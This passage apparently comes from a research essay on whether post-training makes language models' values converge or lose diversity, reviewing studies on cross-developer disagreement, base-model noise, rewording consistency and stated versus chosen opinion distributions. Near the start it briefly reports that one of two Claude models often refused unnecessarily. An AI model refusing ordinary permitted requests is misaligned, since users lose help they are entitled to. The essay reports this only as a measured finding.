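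The stress-testing results fit this explanation. All five OpenAI models failed a check against OpenAI's specification on 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and on 5.1% of scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with each other. Unclear rules could cause both the disagreement and the failures, but so could difficult requests. The three judge models that ran the check also agreed only moderately with each other.

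Models from the same developer can differ too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini disagreed strongly in at least 10,160 scenarios, and Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in at least 9,245. Many of the disagreements between the two Claude models involved unnecessary refusals by one of them. A shared specification therefore doesn't guarantee the same behavior, and some of the differences between models come from how readily they refuse.

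### What pulls models together and apart

Developers often train on text from the same few models. Tulu 2 and Vicuna, for example, were both trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Models trained to imitate the same model's outputs will tend to pick up the same values. Public preference datasets such as UltraFeedback could have a similar effect, but in ordinary preference datasets the preferred and rejected responses differ little in the values they express. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible reasons for the similar answers they found, but they didn't test either.

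Models from different developers could also become more alike if their reward models score answers similarly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and judge models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model arbitrarily scores one of two equally good answers higher, every model trained with it would learn that preference.

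This evidence is weaker than it looks. When people rate answers almost equally, their ratings vary too little for any score to correlate strongly with them, so a reward model's scores would match the ratings less well even if the model were equally accurate on all answers. Jiang and colleagues also don't show that different reward models arbitrarily prefer the same answers.

However, developers use different specifications, raters and base models, which could keep their models from becoming more alike. The earlier experiments showed that different instruction data can give copies of one base model different stances, and that differences from pretraining can remain after identical later training. The training algorithm can matter too, since the models Murthy and colleagues trained became more alike on one measure under PPO but not under DPO.

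Which influence wins can depend on how far training goes. Suppose training moves each model a share k of the way from its base model's score on some value to its developer's target. If the starting scores and targets are independent, the variance between models afterward is:

(1 − k)² × variance of starting scores + k² × variance of targets

The following table assumes that the starting scores have a variance of 1. The targets are either identical or have a variance of 2.

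| Share of the way to the target | Identical targets | Different targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If developers train toward different targets, their models first become more alike, because training removes the differences between their base models, and then move apart as each approaches its own target. Lightly tuned research models could therefore converge while heavily trained commercial models diverge, even if the targets vary equally in both groups.

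### A comparison that could identify the stage

Most of these comparisons use only finished models, and those that include base models skip the stages in between. They can't show whether instruction tuning or preference optimization made different developers' models more or less alike.

To find out, researchers would need the base, instruction-tuned and preference-optimized versions of models from several developers. They would put the same questions to every version at the same sampling settings, then calculate the average distance between answers over all pairs of developers at each stage, keeping the same set of developers throughout. The main obstacle is that many developers don't publish the intermediate versions. The Allen Institute does, but researchers can't test whether developers converge using only one developer's models.

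In a controlled experiment, researchers could tune four base models on each of three instruction datasets, then train each of the twelve resulting models on each of three preference datasets, giving 36 final models. If models with the same instruction data but different base models moved closer together during instruction tuning, the shared data would be the likely cause. If final models with different preference data were further apart than those with the same preference data, preference optimization would be driving them apart.

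Bhatia and colleagues have already trained and scored many of the models needed for a smaller version of this study, so they could calculate the distances between models from their existing results. This would show how shared or different training data can affect the spread between models, but not how commercial developers' own data has affected it.

Either comparison would need many answers to each question, because sampling noise can look like convergence. Suppose two models are identical at every stage, and researchers estimate each model's probability of answering "yes" to a question from five answers. If the true probability is 0.5 before tuning, the two estimates will differ by 0.25 on average. If it is 0.95 after tuning, they will differ by only 0.08 on average. The models would therefore seem to have become much more alike.

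## Whether the measured loss of diversity is real

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to contested questions lost 78% of their semantic diversity during post-training. That figure would overstate the loss if much of the base model's variety was noise, or if the finished model combines in one answer views that the base model spread over many. The finished model may also retain information about opinions that it no longer gives as answers. Some evidence supports each explanation, but none accounts for all of the narrowing.

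### Varied answers from base models may be noise

A base model often continues a question instead of answering it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives an example in which one of a base model's five replies was a block of JSON, a data format. Such a reply makes the model's output more varied but expresses no view.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid stray text by reading the probability of each answer letter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) did this for 43 models, using 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to favor the letter "A", whatever answer it stood for, so the team averaged each model's probabilities over different orders of the answers. After this correction, the base models gave the available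 answers almost equal probability, whatever the question.

How much people's answers vary depends on the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that reproduced people's answers would be varied on sex and nearly unanimous on births. After instruction tuning, the variety in the models' answers differed more from question to question than before.

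This finding also affects the early opinion surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that, in other surveys too, a model tends to look most similar to whichever group's answers are closest to an even split. This supports the earlier suspicion about the high scores of the small base model ada.

However, averaging over answer orders can itself create apparent variety. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to whichever of two answers comes first. Its entropy is 0.47 bits in either order, but averaging the two orders gives an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. The smaller models in the study were close to this because they strongly favored one letter. Questions about a model's own sex or income are also a poor test of its values.

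### Rewording the question

If an answer reflects a value, it should stay the same when the question is reworded. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, such as "all authority should be questioned". They ran post-trained models at temperature 0, so the same prompt always got the same answer. When they varied the introductory question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", a Mistral model gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23.

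The models' overall political lean was steadier, with both scoring as left-wing and libertarian under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires.

Finished models can therefore be more varied than they look. Repeating one prompt sixteen times, as Karouzos and colleagues did, misses any variety that appears when users word the same question differently. Some of that extra variety is noise, as it is in base models.

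Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base models with their tuned versions, using a set of about 8,000 questions. They measured how much a model's answer probabilities changed between related questions on one topic, where 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on controversial topics in the United States:

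| | Average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Tuned | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The base model was more consistent on average and about equally consistent on every topic. The tuned model hardly changed its answers on women's rights but changed them a lot on euthanasia. Most tuned models were also less consistent than their base models when the team reworded a single question, although the paper contradicts itself about whether this was true of Llama 3.

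Base models' low inconsistency scores seem to show that their answers aren't noise, but the measure also gives low scores to nearly even splits. Suppose a base model answers one question 55/45 and a related one 45/55. Its favored answer has changed, but the total variation distance is only 0.10. For a tuned model that goes from 95/5 to 5/95, the distance is 0.90. A model that always split its probability evenly would be perfectly consistent without favoring any answer. We would expect nearly even splits to produce low scores that hardly differ between topics. Moore and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they treat consistency as only a necessary condition for having a value.

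People also answered some of the questions, and their average was 0.29. This doesn't show that models are more consistent than people, because each person's answer is recorded as 100% for one option, so any change of mind counts as a complete reversal.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, got the opposite result with a measure that doesn't give even splits a higher score. They ranked 301 values for the base and tuned versions of five models, once from the actions the models chose in short answers and once from the order of the arguments in long ones. The two rankings correlated very weakly for base models and somewhat more strongly after tuning. Rankings from repeated long answers to the same questions also agreed more after tuning.

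The two studies are compatible if base models' choices are mostly noise. The probabilities a base model assigns to different values would then barely change from question to question, but the small differences would reorder the values each time. However, the prompt for long answers included an instruction to start with the arguments the model agreed with. A base model may not follow that instruction, in which case the order of its arguments is not evidence of its preferences.

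### Separating noise from disagreement

Noise can considerably inflate a measured loss of diversity. Suppose half of a base model's replies are on topic and split 80/20 between support and opposition. The other half are irrelevant, and a classifier labels them "support" or "oppose" at random. The labels then split 65/35, with an entropy of 0.93 bits. If the tuned model's replies are all on topic and split 90/10, their entropy is 0.47 bits. Measured entropy falls by almost half a bit, but entropy among on-topic replies falls by only about 0.25 bits.

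A fair comparison has to get the base model to answer the question in the first place. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* includes a comparison of this kind, in which the researchers put written instructions and three sample questions with helpful answers before each prompt. They then measured the overlap between answers to the same question, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either:

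| Questions | Llama 2 base | Base with examples | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Without any training, the examples produced about a third of the total increase in overlap on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended requests. Subtracting this share from the apparent narrowing is an imperfect correction, because the instructions also asked for respectful and harmless answers, which may have narrowed the views expressed.

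Researchers would also need to set aside replies that take no position, report how many there were, and vary the wording and order of the options. They could then separate variety within each wording from variety between wordings, just as pooled entropy divides into a part within models and a part between them.

Even then, a model that picks answers at random and a model that reproduces a divided population could give the same totals. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that could distinguish them. People's values form a pattern. For example, someone who values power over others highly usually values caring for them less. The team gave six models, including GPT-4, a 57-item questionnaire 300 times for each type of prompt, and checked whether the answers within each session showed the human pattern.

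With a standard prompt, the model's answers within a session did not match the pattern found in people. The match was much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. If a base model's varied answers came from a mixture of human perspectives, its answers within a session should show some of this pattern, whereas random answers would show none.

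Noise mainly weakens comparisons that start from a base model. It could explain a good part of the drop that Karouzos and colleagues measured at instruction tuning, and some of the extra words that Biedma and colleagues got from base models. DPO then reduced the diversity of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers on contested questions from 35% to 24% of the base model's level. Noise can't easily explain this reduction, because the model had already learned to answer questions before that stage. Noise in base models also doesn't affect direct comparisons between tuned models and people. Skobelev and colleagues made such a comparison and found that three of four tuned models gave answers that were too uniform.

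### Several views in one answer

Post-training could also make answers more alike by combining in one answer views that the base model gave in separate answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* tests this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. It uses 434 questions on disputed matters, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to get better at managing time. The base model gave five answers to each.

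The researchers tested whether alignment had removed useful information. GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful each base model answer was and how fully the chat model's answer covered its information. The base answers with the most information missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, which suggests that alignment had not suppressed much useful content.

GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both". The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long on average, which left room for both sides. Its stance also varied less across its five answers to a question, even though each answer typically covered more viewpoints than the base model's did.

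Röttger and colleagues found the same behavior in other models. When they listed the four options of the Political Compass Test but didn't insist on a choice, all ten models often failed to pick one, and four never picked one. Of 100 such replies, 63 argued for both sides of the proposition, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals. When told to choose, the GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 81% of the time. Forced choices can therefore turn a two-sided answer into a one-sided one, and a study that measures only the probabilities of answer letters can't detect two-sided answers.

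Merging several positions into one answer could explain part of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured, since they didn't count the positions in each answer. But the evidence that little of value disappeared has limits. GPT-4 has itself been through alignment and may rate a one-sided or unpopular answer as unhelpful, in which case losing that answer would not count as a loss. Also, many of the disputed questions are about facts, and the researchers say they did not study subjective questions related to identity, where others had found less diversity.

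A two-sided answer also doesn't show how common each side is. The same balanced paragraph can result whether views split 90/10 or 50/50. Such an answer increases the range of viewpoints without restoring distributional pluralism.

The researchers also found that a base model could closely imitate the chat model when its prompt included sample answers and a summary of the answer to imitate. They concluded that alignment adds little that the base model couldn't already produce. To show that no views were lost, they would have had to test whether the chat model can still produce the answers it no longer gives by default.

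Nair and Wang told each model to write 5, 10 or 20 different arguments about each question, then pooled the arguments that appealed to the same value, such as honesty. To measure variety, they compressed the pooled text, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. Tuning changed this measure only slightly for most models, though the paper is unclear about the direction of some changes. Nair and Wang conclude that alignment can preserve different perspectives on a value.

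But their prompt asked for different arguments, and the pooled text came from many different questions, including 1,360 everyday dilemmas. A model that gave the same argument for honesty every time it saw a particular dilemma would still produce varied text, because the dilemmas differ. The result suggests that tuned models can still write varied arguments on request, but it doesn't show how many positions they present when nobody asks for several.

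The evidence on merging therefore counts more against the claim that models have become one-sided than against the claim that their answers have become alike. This evidence also depends on answer length, since a model that has to reply in one word can't present both sides.

### What a model states and what it answers

A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still describe how people disagree. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares two distributions for the same survey question. The "behavior distribution" is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter when it has to choose one. The "knowledge distribution" is the set of percentages it writes when asked how people's answers are distributed.

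In an illustration of the two formats, a model asked how important family is gives "rather important" a probability of 65% and "very important" 21%. When it writes out the distribution of answers instead, it gives "very important" 40% and "rather important" 35%. If the software always picks the most likely answer in the first format, every user gets "rather important", even though "very important" has the larger share in the written distribution.

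The team tested three post-trained models on the World Values Survey. The next table gives the average entropy of their answers, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means an even split:

| | Behavior | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.168 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.514 | 0.827 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.415 | 0.871 |

The average for people was 0.766, and the country with the most concentrated answers had 0.663. All three models' answers were more concentrated than those of any of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, but the distributions the models stated were somewhat flatter than people's on average. When the models were asked to predict a particular country's answers, the most likely answer differed between their answer distribution and their stated distribution on 37% of questions.

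The stated distributions matched people's answers better than the behavior distributions did, with average scores of 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. But the two identified people's most common answer about equally well. The stated distributions scored higher mainly because they spread the percentages more evenly.

An even spread can match a country by accident, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu warn. When the prompt named no country, the distributions stated by OLMo matched Mongolia's better than those of any other country except the United States, even though its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be close to uniform:

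| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated distribution | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |

OLMo's stated distribution scores better than equal percentages for every answer by 0.092 for the United States, but by only 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.017 for Myanmar. It therefore seems to contain some information about American opinion but little about opinion in the other two countries.

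To correct this, the team mixed the two distributions, giving the behavior distribution just enough weight that its most likely answer is usually the mixture's too. Across six models and three surveys, this raised the agreement from 71.6% to 95.6% of questions, while the average distance from people's answers grew from 0.288 to 0.338. It also moved Mongolia from second place to tenth for OLMo. The mixture describes the model better but doesn't change the model's answers.

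These results weaken the case for narrowing, but less than noise or merging does. They suggest that models retain some knowledge of divided opinion, but confirm that the models' own answers are concentrated. Since all the models had already been post-trained, the comparison can't show how much post-training changed either distribution.

The size of the concentration is less certain, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that even instruction-tuned models gave more varied answers than any human population they examined. They tested older models and averaged over different orders of the options, which can make the answers of a model that favors certain letters or positions look evenly spread. Liu, Kaneko and Chu don't mention such averaging, so some of the concentration they measured may come from a preference for a letter or position.

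Users who ask for a short answer get a narrower range of views than the model can describe. If a million people ask a yes-or-no question in the same words, and the software always picks the most likely answer, they all get the same reply, even if the model would give the correct 55/45 split in public opinion when asked for it. Users could ask for that split or for the arguments on both sides, but those who take the short answer at face value have no reason to.
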